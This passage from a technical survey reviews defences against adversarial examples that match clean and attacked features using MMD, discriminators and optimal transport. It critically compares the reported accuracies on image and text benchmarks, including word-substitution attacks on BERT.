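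The attack as printed raises a more serious doubt about the robust accuracies. Each step increases the sum of the squared MMD and 0.01 times the classification loss. A higher MMD makes the batch easier to detect, so an attacker trying to reach the undefended classifier would lower it. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, the robust accuracies may well be too high.

Evasion matters most on ImageNet. Raising the detection threshold from 0.025 to 0.030 reduced robust accuracy from 53.75% to 0.46%, because the attacked batches then skipped the denoiser. Their squared MMD apparently lay between the two thresholds, not far above the working threshold of 0.02, so an attack that lowered it by a third could bypass the defence. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that such an attack would be weaker than an unrestricted one, but this may not apply here, because their test refits its kernel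 to the incoming images and this detector doesn't.

Batches that mix clean and attacked images are another difficulty. On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy was 91.22% when 10% of each batch was attacked and 81.77% when 30% was. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues attribute the early drop to batches that the detector passed as clean. A single attacked image among 99 clean ones would change the MMD very little, so an attacker who needs only one misclassification could hide the image in an otherwise clean batch.

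Unlike adversarial training, the approach doesn't require changing the classifier. Training the other components for the CIFAR-10 network took 56 minutes on two A100 graphics cards. Because the kernel uses frozen features, training can't lower the MMD by shrinking them. But at test time the system needs an extra network, a threshold and a full batch of images. An adversarially trained classifier can label a single image immediately, and its robustness doesn't depend on the other images in a batch.

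The two defences can also work together. Adding the detector and denoiser to four kinds of adversarially trained classifier raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points when batches held 25 images, all of them attacked.

### Word substitutions in text

For text classifiers, marginal matching did much better than a classification loss on the same attacked examples. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applied the matching to the language models BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

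The attacks replace words with others of similar meaning. They query the classifier and search greedily for replacements that lower its confidence, without using gradients. They consider up to 50 candidates per word and use a sentence encoder to reject versions whose meaning has changed too much. This limit on the change in meaning replaces the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

The four attacks draw their candidates from different sources. PWWS uses WordNet, a dictionary of related words, and BERTAttack uses a language model's predictions. TextFooler looks for nearby words in a vector space built to separate synonyms from antonyms, and TextBugger uses general-purpose word vectors and spelling changes.

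SemRoDe attacks 10% of the training texts in advance, then minimises the classification loss on clean texts plus a weighted distance between the clean and adversarial features. Unlike ATDA, it has no classification loss on attacked texts. Formento and colleagues tried several distances, including an optimal transport cost, which is the least total cost of moving one group of features onto the other.

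The next table gives BERT's accuracy (%) on film reviews. All the methods except ordinary training and FreeLB++ used TextFooler to make the attacked training texts. FreeLB++ uses a form of min-max training that perturbs the word embeddings.

| Training | Clean | PWWS | BERTAttack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| Added adversarial loss | 86.8 | 25.8 | 34.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
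| FreeLB++ | 84.2 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| L2 distance | 85.4 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| CORAL | 86.0 | 27.0 | 37.8 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| Optimal transport | 85.6 | 37.4 | 35.6 | 28.6 | 13.4 |
| MMD | 85.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |

Accuracy under TextFooler was more than twice as high with the MMD as with the added adversarial loss, while clean accuracy was one point lower. The gain was even larger for RoBERTa, whose accuracy under TextFooler was 54.8% with the MMD and 21.0% with the adversarial loss. Generating the attacked texts and training with the MMD took about a quarter of the computing time of FreeLB++.

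The choice of distance mattered as much as the decision to match. The L2 distance made the classifier less robust than ordinary training did. Optimal transport was unstable and worked only in a narrow range of settings. Formento and colleagues suggest that the MMD did best because it relies on simpler statistics, which can be estimated from small batches. This explanation is plausible for CORAL in particular, which has to estimate 295,296 distinct covariances among BERT's 768 features from a typical batch of about 64 texts.

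The gains also carried over between attacks. BERT's accuracy under TextBugger rose from 5.8% to between 28.2% and 29.4%, depending on which of the four attacks generated the training texts. ATDA's matching did not transfer in this way from FGSM to PGD. This may be because the four text attacks use similar search methods and differ mainly in where they get their words, whereas PGD searches parts of the box that FGSM never reaches.

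All four attacks also use the classifier's confidence to choose replacements. If training makes that confidence a poor guide, accuracy can rise because the attacks miss harmful substitutions that still exist, as can happen with masked gradients. Formento and colleagues expect their models to remain vulnerable to an attacker who can change the word vectors directly, since training never covers such changes.

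SemRoDe also acknowledges that its distance ignores classes, so reducing it may not bring a class's attacked texts closer to that class's clean texts. With two classes and no classification loss on attacked texts, the objective even permits a complete swap, where the attacked texts of each class match the clean texts of the other. The higher accuracies show that training didn't end in such a swap, but matching within each class might have raised them further.

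## Training a discriminator to tell clean from adversarial features

As the classifier trains, a domain discriminator learns to separate clean features from adversarial ones, and the feature extractor learns to make them inseparable. Unlike the MMD, the discriminator does not depend on a kernel chosen in advance.

### What the discriminator's accuracy estimates

The MMD is also the largest difference in averages that any function $f$ in a certain set $\mathcal{F}$ can produce:

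$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}f(z)-\mathbb{E}_{Q}f(z)\Big)$$

The kernel determines $\mathcal{F}$, and the best $f$ has a simple formula. Its value at each point $z$ is proportional to $z$'s average similarity to clean features minus its average similarity to adversarial ones. A discriminator replaces $\mathcal{F}$ with the functions that a neural network can compute. The best of these has no formula, so one has to search for it by gradient descent.

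Suppose a batch has equal numbers of clean and adversarial features, and the discriminator classifies a fraction $a$ of them correctly. Bashivan and colleagues estimate the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ divergence as $2(2a-1)$, which is 0 at chance, 1 at 75% accuracy and 2 at 100%. The domain-adaptation bound adds half the divergence to the clean error. If the best discriminator is 75% accurate, the bound therefore allows an attack to add up to 50 percentage points of error, even if $\lambda$ is zero. To keep the increase within five points, the best discriminator must be at most 52.5% accurate.

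Accuracy is also related to the total variation distance, since the best possible discriminator is right with probability $\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big)$. If the discriminator receives each image's class, the distance in this formula becomes $\sum_y\pi_y\,\mathrm{TV}(P_y,Q_y)$, which limits the gap between adversarial and clean error under class-conditional matching. This is a good reason to give the discriminator the label. A trained discriminator is never better than the best possible one, so its accuracy on new images tends to underestimate the distance.

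### Three updates per batch

Adversarial feature desensitization (AFD), the method of Bashivan and colleagues, first runs PGD against the current classifier to get an attacked version $x'$ of each image $x$. Let $D(z,y)$ be the discriminator's output for features $z$ and class $y$, positive for "clean" and negative for "adversarial", and let $S(t)=\log(1+e^t)$. Training then makes three updates:

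1. Change the extractor $g$ and the head to lower the cross-entropy on clean images.
2. Change the discriminator to lower $S\big(-D(g(x),y)\big)+S\big(D(g(x'),y)\big)$.
3. Change the extractor to lower $S\big(-D(g(x'),y)\big)$.

If the discriminator outputs −2 for an attacked image, the loss in the third update is 2.13. The loss falls to 0.69 at an output of 0 and to 0.13 at +2, where the discriminator classifies the image as clean.

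AFD never trains its classification head on attacked images, so any robustness has to come from moving adversarial features to where the head already classifies them correctly. This makes AFD a more direct test of feature matching than ATDA, which also used a classification loss on attacked images.

The discriminator has three fully connected layers with 512 units each, followed by a layer that uses a dot product to bring in the class. The classes therefore share most of the discriminator, which helps when a batch has only about 13 images of each. On MNIST, increasing the depth from one layer to three raised accuracy under PGD from 85.96% to 97.03%. Bashivan and colleagues also normalise the features before passing them to the head and the discriminator, which should prevent the extractor from lowering its loss by shrinking them.

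### Unstable training and the Wasserstein variant

In ordinary training, every update lowers the same loss. Here the discriminator and the extractor have opposing goals, and their updates may never settle.

If the discriminator separates the features too well, the extractor can be left with almost no gradient. Suppose the extractor were trained to raise the discriminator's loss on attacked images, $S(D)$. At a discriminator output of −10, the slope of this loss is only about 0.00005. The loss in AFD's third update has a slope of nearly −1 at the same output. The extractor's gradient could still be small, though, because it also passes through the discriminator, whose output may hardly change near the adversarial features.

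The Wasserstein variant of AFD uses the discriminator's output directly, without $S$:

$$L_D=-D(g(x),y)+D(g(x'),y),\qquad L_g=-D(g(x'),y)$$

The slope with respect to the output now has the same size everywhere. If the discriminator's own slope is at most 1, the largest difference it can achieve between the two averages is the Wasserstein distance, an optimal transport cost in which each move costs its length. (The appendix prints $L_g$ with the clean image $x$. That would push the two groups apart, so it is presumably a misprint.)

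Removing $S$ does not stop the two networks from chasing each other. Suppose all clean features are at 0, all adversarial features are at $p$, and the discriminator is $D(z)=qz$. The discriminator tries to raise $D(0)-D(p)=-pq$, while the extractor tries to raise $D(p)=pq$. If both take a step of size $\eta$ at once, the new values are

$$p+\eta q\quad\text{and}\quad q-\eta p$$

The solution is $p=q=0$, but each step multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Limiting the discriminator's slope prevents this growth, although the values may still circle the solution. Bashivan and colleagues use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

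A further risk is mode collapse, where the extractor maps attacked images to a few regions of feature space that the discriminator classifies as clean. Bashivan and colleagues suggest that the Wasserstein variant did better because it avoids both vanishing gradients and mode collapse, but they did not measure either.

### Results on four datasets

All the networks in the next table are ResNet-18s. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, under PGD and under AutoAttack, in that order. The perturbation budget is 0.3 on MNIST, 0.031 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.015 on Tiny ImageNet.

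| Dataset | Min-max | TRADES | AFD | AFD, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.35 / 95.66 / 89.99 | 99.14 / 94.81 / 88.66 | 99.24 / 95.72 / 88.79 | 99.14 / 97.68 / 90.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.92 / 40.07 / 36.14 | 81.94 / 53.3 / 43.48 | 86.82 / 44.35 / 34.46 | 85.95 / 59.38 / 37.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.49 / 18.54 / 18.30 | 60.32 / 25.11 / 21.10 | 60.95 / 18.06 / 16.31 | 58.87 / 22.35 / 18.00 |
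| Tiny ImageNet | 43.80 / 12.62 / 9.48 | 37.70 / 13.26 / 12.57 | not reported | 47.70 / 11.49 / 9.45 |

The Wasserstein variant's accuracy under AutoAttack was within 1.2 points of min-max training's on every dataset, and its clean accuracy was 2.4 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 3.9 points higher on Tiny ImageNet. TRADES was more robust on all the datasets except MNIST. Matching features within each class can therefore produce real robustness without a classification loss on attacked images, but in these experiments it did not produce more robustness than the established methods.

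The min-max baseline was also weak. Wang and colleagues' min-max ResNet-18 scored 46.74% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same budget, more than nine points above the Wasserstein variant. Its clean accuracy was three points lower than the Wasserstein variant's. Bashivan and colleagues did not repeat many of their runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

On CIFAR-10, an epoch of AFD took 31% longer than one of min-max training and 4% longer than one of TRADES. The discriminator adds little training time because generating the attacks takes most of it.

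### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

The Wasserstein variant's 22-point drop on CIFAR-10 suggests that PGD often failed to find perturbations that existed. Results at larger budgets also suggest this. Bashivan and colleagues measured the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, up to 32/255, or about an eighth of a pixel value's full range. Under PGD, the area corresponds to an average accuracy of 56% for the Wasserstein variant and 32% for TRADES. Given their accuracies at 0 and 8/255, the Wasserstein variant must have averaged roughly 50% between 8/255 and 32/255, and TRADES about 20%. Under AutoAttack, the same calculation gives only about 11% for the Wasserstein variant. PGD gained little against the Wasserstein variant from a fourfold increase in budget, which is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed.

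Attacks without access to the Wasserstein variant's weights weren't stronger than attacks with access, so another of their signs of masking is missing. The variant's accuracy was 84.74% on PGD images made on an undefended network. This is only weak evidence against masking, because an undefended network is a poor source of attacks on a robust one.

The gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results does not show why PGD was the weaker attack. AutoAttack changes the loss and the step size and adds a gradient-free search, but Bashivan and colleagues report only the combined result. If large logits made the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, changing the loss would be enough to fix PGD. If the loss surface is highly curved, even AutoAttack's 37.33% may be too high. Separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks would help distinguish these explanations.

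The version of AFD with the softplus function $S$ dropped by ten points, about as much as TRADES, so the gap doesn't show that discriminators in general mislead attacks. The Wasserstein variant still had some real robustness, since it scored above the undefended network's 0% under AutoAttack.

Bashivan and colleagues have released their code and trained networks, so other researchers could run these tests. Independent re-evaluations of AFD and the two related methods below are hard to find.

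### Divergence, dimension and a plain norm penalty

Bashivan and colleagues found a close link between the estimated divergence and the error gap, but some link is expected because a larger budget raises both. A more convincing test would compare many networks under the same attack and budget to see whether those with a lower divergence also have a smaller gap.

AFD also produced features that vary in fewer directions. On CIFAR-10, 12 principal components accounted for 99% of the variation, compared with 75 after min-max training and 70 after TRADES. (The main text gives 9 instead of 12. For CIFAR-100 the discrepancy is much larger, 76 in the text and 304 in the appendix.)

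Using fewer feature directions may help a network resist attacks. Huang and colleagues took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and kept only the directions along which its features varied most. As they added directions back, clean accuracy gradually recovered, but robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The directions with little variation apparently helped attacks more than they helped the classifier.

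However, a low count could also mean that each class's features have shrunk almost to a point, since the centres of ten classes span at most nine directions. A low count doesn't guarantee robustness either. On CIFAR-10, AFD's features varied in about a sixth as many directions as those of TRADES, but TRADES was more robust under AutoAttack.

Bashivan and colleagues tried a plain norm penalty, a form of paired matching, on MNIST. It scored about 80%, some 15 points below both min-max training and AFD, so the gap may reflect a poorly chosen weight for the penalty. They describe no search over that weight, although they compared several discriminator designs on the same dataset.

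### Class-aware domain adaptation

Hou and colleagues give their discriminator the features without the class. After four fully connected layers, it has one output for the domain and another that predicts the class of adversarial features. The domain output $d$ has a least-squares loss,

$$\big(d(g(x))-1\big)^2+d(g(x'))^2$$

whose slope grows with the distance from the target, another way to avoid vanishing gradients. Hou and colleagues argue that training the head only on clean images, as AFD also does, reduces overfitting to the training attack.

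On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 and tested it against 20-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Their adversarial training baseline used both clean and PGD images.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.28% | 63.05% | 33.18% | 48.96% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 69.54% | 40.50% | 54.85% |
| Class-aware domain adaptation | 86.55% | 73.93% | 71.31% | 71.59% |

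Hou and colleagues' accuracy of 71.59% under PGD is hard to believe. Huang and colleagues needed a much larger network and 50 million generated images to reach 72.03%, though that was under AutoAttack, a stronger attack that Hou and colleagues did not use. Hou and colleagues also report 73.8% under PGD at half the budget. If their two PGD figures come from the same or similar networks, doubling the budget lowered accuracy by only about two points, which again suggests that the attack was failing.

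The baseline results also look odd, because BIM, which is PGD without the random start, lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy 16 points more than PGD did. Hou and colleagues conclude that the older methods generalise poorly from one attack to another. The attack settings are a more likely cause of the gap, since in Liu and colleagues' tests a PGD-trained network's accuracy differed by only 0.01 points between BIM and PGD.

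The CIFAR-100 results are more plausible. Accuracy under PGD was 29.42%, compared with 27.91% for adversarial training and 29.29% for TRADES. Clean accuracy was 67.81%, about ten points above adversarial training. If these figures hold up, the benefit was almost entirely in clean accuracy.

Hou and colleagues also trained networks with only one of the two discriminator outputs and tested them with the same questionable attacks. The domain output alone greatly improved accuracy under attack compared with ordinary training, even though it used no labels for the attacked images. This objective permits a class swap, so the result is further evidence that swaps don't readily happen in practice. With only the class output, accuracy was noticeably lower under BIM than under PGD. It was steadier with only the domain output.

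### Feature-adaptive adversarial training

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Push Stricter to Decide Better*, added a discriminator to min-max training instead of removing the classification loss on attacked images. Their discriminator has an output for every combination of class and domain, 20 in total on CIFAR-10. It learns to recognise "clean cat" and "adversarial cat" as separate categories, and the extractor tries to make an attacked cat look like a clean cat. For class $k$ and adversarial features $z$, the penalty is

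$$-\log P(\text{clean},k\mid z)=-\log P(k\mid z)-\log P(\text{clean}\mid k,z)$$

The last term matches features within the class, but the term before it is another classification loss on the attacked image, so an improvement over min-max training could come from that loss as well as from matching. The penalty rules out the class swap that Hou and colleagues' objective permits, because the same discriminator learns the classes of both clean and adversarial features.

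DIAL, introduced in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021), adds a discriminator that predicts only the domain, clean or adversarial, to either adversarial training or TRADES. A gradient reversal layer passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so a single backward pass can train the discriminator to separate the features and the extractor to mix them. The strength of the reversed gradient starts small and rises gradually during training.

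The four discriminators differ in what they receive and predict:

| Method | Discriminator receives | Discriminator predicts | Training of the head on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFD | features and class | domain | none |
| Class-aware domain adaptation | features | domain, and class if adversarial | none |
| Feature-adaptive adversarial training | features | class and domain jointly | classification loss |
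| DIAL | features | domain | classification loss or TRADES penalty |

Yin and colleagues and Levi and colleagues both tested the larger WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, at nearly identical budgets:

| Tested by | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Min-max | 85.23% | 48.93% | 32.36% |
| | TRADES | 85.05% | 51.20% | 46.17% |
| | Domain-only discriminator | 89.75% | 54.31% | 49.85% |
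| | Class and domain discriminator | 86.51% | 55.18% | 52.13% |
| Levi and colleagues | Min-max | 85.10% | 56.28% | 51.52% |
| | TRADES | 84.92% | 56.60% | 53.08% |
| | ATDA | 76.91% | 43.27% | 40.08% |
| | DIAL with classification loss | 89.59% | 54.31% | 49.85% |
| | DIAL with TRADES | 85.25% | 58.43% | 53.75% |

In Yin and colleagues' own comparison, their discriminator improved on min-max training by almost 20 points under AutoAttack, but their min-max figure is far too low for this kind of network. Against Levi and colleagues' figures, their method gains only 0.6 points over min-max training and trails TRADES by about a point. On CIFAR-100, it had 62.58% clean accuracy and 27.87% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 trained with min-max had 59.95% and 27.27%, so the plausible benefit is again mainly in clean accuracy.

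The experiment on the value of class labels is also doubtful. Yin and colleagues and Levi and colleagues both report results for a domain-only discriminator with a classification loss, giving accuracy on clean images, under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack for each CIFAR dataset. Five of Yin and colleagues' six figures exactly match Levi and colleagues' figures for DIAL, including all three on CIFAR-100, where Levi and colleagues used a smaller network. At least some of the figures were probably copied from Levi and colleagues' results, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the discriminator class labels.

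When Yin and colleagues added their penalty to other methods on CIFAR-10, it mostly improved either clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD while reducing the other. With TRADES, accuracy under PGD rose by 3.8 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.8. With ATTA, a method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs, clean accuracy rose by 2.9 points and accuracy under PGD fell by 0.8. The penalty made each epoch only 17% longer than in min-max training.

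Levi and colleagues' experiments give the better estimate of what a discriminator adds, because their version of TRADES differs from plain TRADES only in the discriminator, and the spread over three runs was below 0.2 points. The discriminator raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points and accuracy under PGD by 1.8, but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.7. Adding it to a stronger version of TRADES, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, gave almost the same gains, 1.8 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack.

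## Matching features by optimal transport

A discriminator needs its own training, and a badly trained one underestimates the mismatch between clean and adversarial features. Optimal transport instead calculates the mismatch directly, as the least total movement needed to turn one set of features into the other.

### Transport plans and their cost

Take a batch of $n$ images with clean features $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and adversarial features $v_1,\dots,v_n$. The cost matrix lists the price of every possible move, usually the squared distance $C_{ij}=\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert^2$. A transport plan $\pi$ sets how much weight goes from each clean feature to each adversarial one. Every feature carries a weight of $1/n$, so each row and each column of $\pi$ must sum to $1/n$, and no entry may be negative. The optimal transport cost is the lowest total:

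$$\mathrm{OT}=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

With equal weights, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching. For a single feature, sorting both lists and pairing values of equal rank gives such a matching. The marginal gaps in the class-swap example were computed this way.

The transport cost still changes as features move, even when the two sets are far apart. Clean features at ±1 and adversarial ones at ±2 have a squared cost of 1, and moving the adversarial features halfway back lowers it to 0.25. The MMD with a kernel width of 0.1 stayed at 1.00 for the same move. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a general reason to prefer transport. If an attack shifts every feature by the same vector, the transport distance equals the length of that vector, however long it is.

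### The paired cost as an upper limit

Leaving each image with its own attacked version is one of the allowed plans. It puts $\pi_{ii}=1/n$ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, and its cost is the average paired squared distance. The minimum over all plans can't be higher, so

$$\mathrm{OT}\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert u_i-v_i\rVert^2$$

The two sides can be very different. Suppose two images have clean features 0 and 1, and the attack moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The cost matrix is:

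| | Adversarial 0.9 (was 0) | Adversarial 0.1 (was 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Clean 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The paired cost is 0.81, but the best plan matches each clean feature to the other image's adversarial feature, which lowers the cost to 0.01. If the images belong to different classes and the head's boundary is at 0.5, the head misclassifies both adversarial images even though the transport penalty is almost zero.

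The transport cost shrinks once the attacked features have crossed the boundary, as the marginal gap does in the class swap. Its gradient therefore pushes those features further into the wrong class.

The transport penalty behaves much better against weaker attacks. If every feature moves less than half the distance between the two closest clean features in the batch, each clean feature is nearer to its own adversarial partner than to any other adversarial feature. The best plan then keeps all the original pairs, and the transport cost equals the paired cost. By the same reasoning, matches stay within each class if the images of a class cluster tightly and the classes lie far apart. A transport penalty therefore resembles paired or class-conditional matching when attacks mostly fail, but it can pull features in the wrong direction on images where they succeed.

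### Entropy and the Sinkhorn iteration

Exact transport has two drawbacks as a training loss. Computing it takes on the order of $n^3\log n$ operations, and a tiny movement of the features can make the best plan jump from one matching to another, which abruptly changes the gradient. The usual remedy is a term that rewards spread-out plans:

$$\mathrm{OT}_\gamma=\min_\pi\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij}+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\big(n^2\pi_{ij}\big)$$

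The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the plan and the even plan, in which every entry is $1/n^2$. A larger entropy weight $\gamma$ brings the solution closer to the even plan.

The best plan now has the form $\pi_{ij}=a_iK_{ij}b_j$ with $K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\gamma}$, and the Sinkhorn iteration finds the scaling factors $a_i$ and $b_j$:

1. Start with every $b_j=1$.
2. Set $a_i=\dfrac{1/n}{\sum_j K_{ij}b_j}$, which makes every row sum to $1/n$.
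3. Set $b_j=\dfrac{1/n}{\sum_i K_{ij}a_i}$, which makes every column sum to $1/n$ but may disturb the rows.
4. Repeat the last two steps until rows and columns are both right.

In the example with $\gamma=1$, the entries of $K$ are $e^{-0.81}=0.445$ for the original partners and $e^{-0.01}=0.990$ for the exchanged ones. Scaling each row to sum to one half changes them to 0.155 and 0.345. The columns then also sum to one half, so the iteration stops after one pass. The plan leaves 31% of the weight with the original partners, and its transport cost is 0.26. With $\gamma=0.1$, it leaves 0.03% there and the transport cost is 0.010, which is practically optimal.

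One pass takes about $n^2$ operations. A batch of 128 images has a cost matrix of 16,384 entries, so even fifty passes take very little compute compared with running a large classifier on the same images. Exact transport would also be practical at this size, so the smoother gradient is a better reason than speed for using the entropy term.

### The Sinkhorn divergence and its MMD limit

Spreading out the plan has a side effect. With $\gamma=1$, the regularised cost between the clean features 0 and 1 and an identical copy of themselves is 0.380, but the cost to the adversarial features 0.1 and 0.9 is only 0.332. A network minimising $\mathrm{OT}_\gamma$ would thus prefer a shrunken copy of the clean features to an exact one. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts each set's cost to itself:

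$$S_\gamma(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\gamma(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\gamma(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\gamma(Q,Q)$$

Feydy and colleagues proved that for features in a bounded region, and for any positive entropy weight, the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For the example it takes these values:

| Entropy weight | Weight left with original partners | Cost of the plan | Sinkhorn divergence |
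|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.010 | 0.0101 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.258 | 0.0073 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.394 | 0.0008 |
| unlimited | 50% | 0.410 | 0 |

As the weight grows, the plan approaches the even one, which ignores the costs. With $u,u'$ drawn independently from the clean features and $v,v'$ from the adversarial ones, the divergence approaches

$$\mathbb{E}\,C(u,v)-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\,C(u,u')-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\,C(v,v')$$

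Apart from a factor of one half, this is a squared MMD with $-C$ as the kernel. When the cost is the squared distance, every term cancels except the squared distance between the two means. Both sets in the example have a mean of 0.5, so the limit is zero even though the sets differ. At a large but finite weight, the divergence is positive for unequal distributions, as the theorem requires, but it depends on little besides the means. Using the unsquared distance as the cost avoids this problem, because the limit is then positive whenever the two distributions differ.

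Whether an entropy weight is large depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature quadruples the squared costs, so the plan is the same as with the original features and a quarter of the entropy weight.

### Transport on small batches

Computing transport between whole datasets usually takes too much computation, so researchers average the transport cost over small batches. When the two batches are drawn independently, this average is too high. Suppose both distributions put half their weight on 0 and half on 1, so the true cost is zero. Two batches of two values each have an average transport cost of 0.375, because one batch often contains more ones than the other. With batches of 128, the average is still about 0.05.

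In *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein*, Fatras, Zine and colleagues (2019) describe the averaged cost as an implicitly regularised version of the original problem. Its gradients can be estimated without bias, but it is no longer a distance. Their *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* (2021) adds a correction that restores some of the lost properties. In *On Transportation of Mini-batches*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) propose matching whole batches with one another before averaging.

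Small batches can also force wrong matches. *Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation* (2021) gives an example with points $(0,i)$ whose true partners are $(1,i)$, for $i$ from 1 to 5. If the left batch contains points 1, 2 and 3 and the right batch contains points 3, 4 and 5, the matching that minimizes total squared distance sends 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. The point $(0,3)$ is mismatched even though its true partner is in the batch, and the average squared distance is 5 instead of 1. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2023), averaging mini-batch plans spreads each point's weight over more partners than a plan computed on the full dataset would.

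Independent batches are even harder to compare in higher dimensions. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) gives a sampling error of order $n^{-1/d}$ for exact transport with $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, and $n^{-1/2}$ for the MMD and the Sinkhorn divergence. At those rates, halving the error for ten logits takes 1,024 times as many images with exact transport and four times as many with the MMD or the Sinkhorn divergence, although the constant for the Sinkhorn divergence depends on the entropy weight.

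Adversarial training escapes the worst of this if the adversarial batch holds attacked versions of the same images as the clean batch. If the attack leaves every feature where it was, the cost is exactly zero, whatever the batch size. For exact transport, the average cost per batch then lies between two familiar quantities:

$$\mathrm{OT}_{\text{whole dataset}}\le\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{OT}_{\text{batch}}\big]\le\text{average paired cost}$$

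The right-hand inequality follows from applying the one already shown to each batch. For the left-hand inequality, averaging the best plans of all possible batches gives an allowed plan for the whole dataset, because every image appears equally often on both sides. The cost of this plan is therefore at least that of the best plan for the dataset. A batch of one image gives the paired cost, and larger batches can only lower the average. In the two-image example, the average falls from 0.81 with batches of one to 0.01 with a batch of two. Small batches therefore make the penalty stricter and move it towards paired matching, which is probably an advantage here.

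### Sinkhorn adversarial training

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, put the Sinkhorn divergence into a training loss. They objected that matching means and covariances, as ATDA does, aligns the representations only partially and can make training unstable. Sinkhorn adversarial training compares the whole distributions instead. Its loss for a batch $X$ of clean images with attacked versions $X'$ and labels $Y$ is

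$$L_{\text{class}}\big(f(X'),Y\big)+S_\gamma\big(f(X),f(X')\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on attacked images, as in min-max training. The divergence uses squared Euclidean distance and has no separate weight. Bouniot and colleagues write the same $f$ in both terms, which suggests that the representations are the logits.

For each batch of 128 images, the algorithm attacks the current network with seven steps of PGD, runs 50 Sinkhorn iterations to compute the divergence, and updates the network on the sum of the classification loss and the divergence. There is no separate term for classifying clean images correctly, but the attack covers them because a clean image that the network misclassifies is already a successful attack within the budget. The classification loss also counteracts the transport term on images that have crossed the decision boundary, which the transport term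 pulls in the wrong direction.

Bouniot and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 and compared it with their own reproductions of earlier methods under a ten-step PGD attack. Besides accuracy at one budget, they report the area under the accuracy curve, expressed as the average accuracy up to a budget of 16/255 or 30/255. They use this measure because one defence can be better against small perturbations and another against large ones. In the table, "mixed" means a classification loss on both clean and attacked images. The training budget was 8/255, except in the column for CIFAR-100 at 4/255, where it was 4/255.

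| Training | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | CIFAR-10, average to 16/255 | CIFAR-10, average to 30/255 | CIFAR-100 at 4/255 | CIFAR-100, average to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 0.02% | 8.8% | 4.69% | 0.95% | 6.03% |
| Min-max | 46.26% | 49.37% | 31.54% | 39.91% | 27.27% |
| Mixed | 46.46% | 49.27% | 30.01% | 39.8% | 27.80% |
| ATDA | 42.1% | 46.19% | 27.94% | 40.64% | 28.59% |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 49.31% | 51.93% | 35.12% | 42.09% | 29.69% |

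Sinkhorn adversarial training performed best in every column, beating min-max training by three points on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. But much of its lead in the averages comes from very large perturbations. Its mean accuracy between 16/255 and 30/255 was 15.9%, compared with 11.2% for min-max training, as calculated from the two CIFAR-10 averages. With the smaller ResNet-20, the averages up to 16/255 were 44.26% for Sinkhorn adversarial training and 44.18% for min-max training, so almost all of the lead came from larger perturbations. Bouniot and colleagues consider perturbations above 16/255 visible and outside the scope of adversarial examples.

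On CIFAR-100, the method lost accuracy on clean images and small perturbations, which the averages don't show. Under the trust-region attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, it was less accurate than the other defences at small budgets. Its average accuracy for budgets up to 16/255 was 27.80%, compared with 30.15% for ATDA.

### ATDA with iterative attacks

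The same experiments also test a version of ATDA that Bouniot and colleagues describe as mixed training plus the mean and covariance terms, without the margin term. They apparently trained it on PGD images, since its 42.1% is far above the 8% that Liu and colleagues found after FGSM training. The mixed row then gives the result without the two matching terms.

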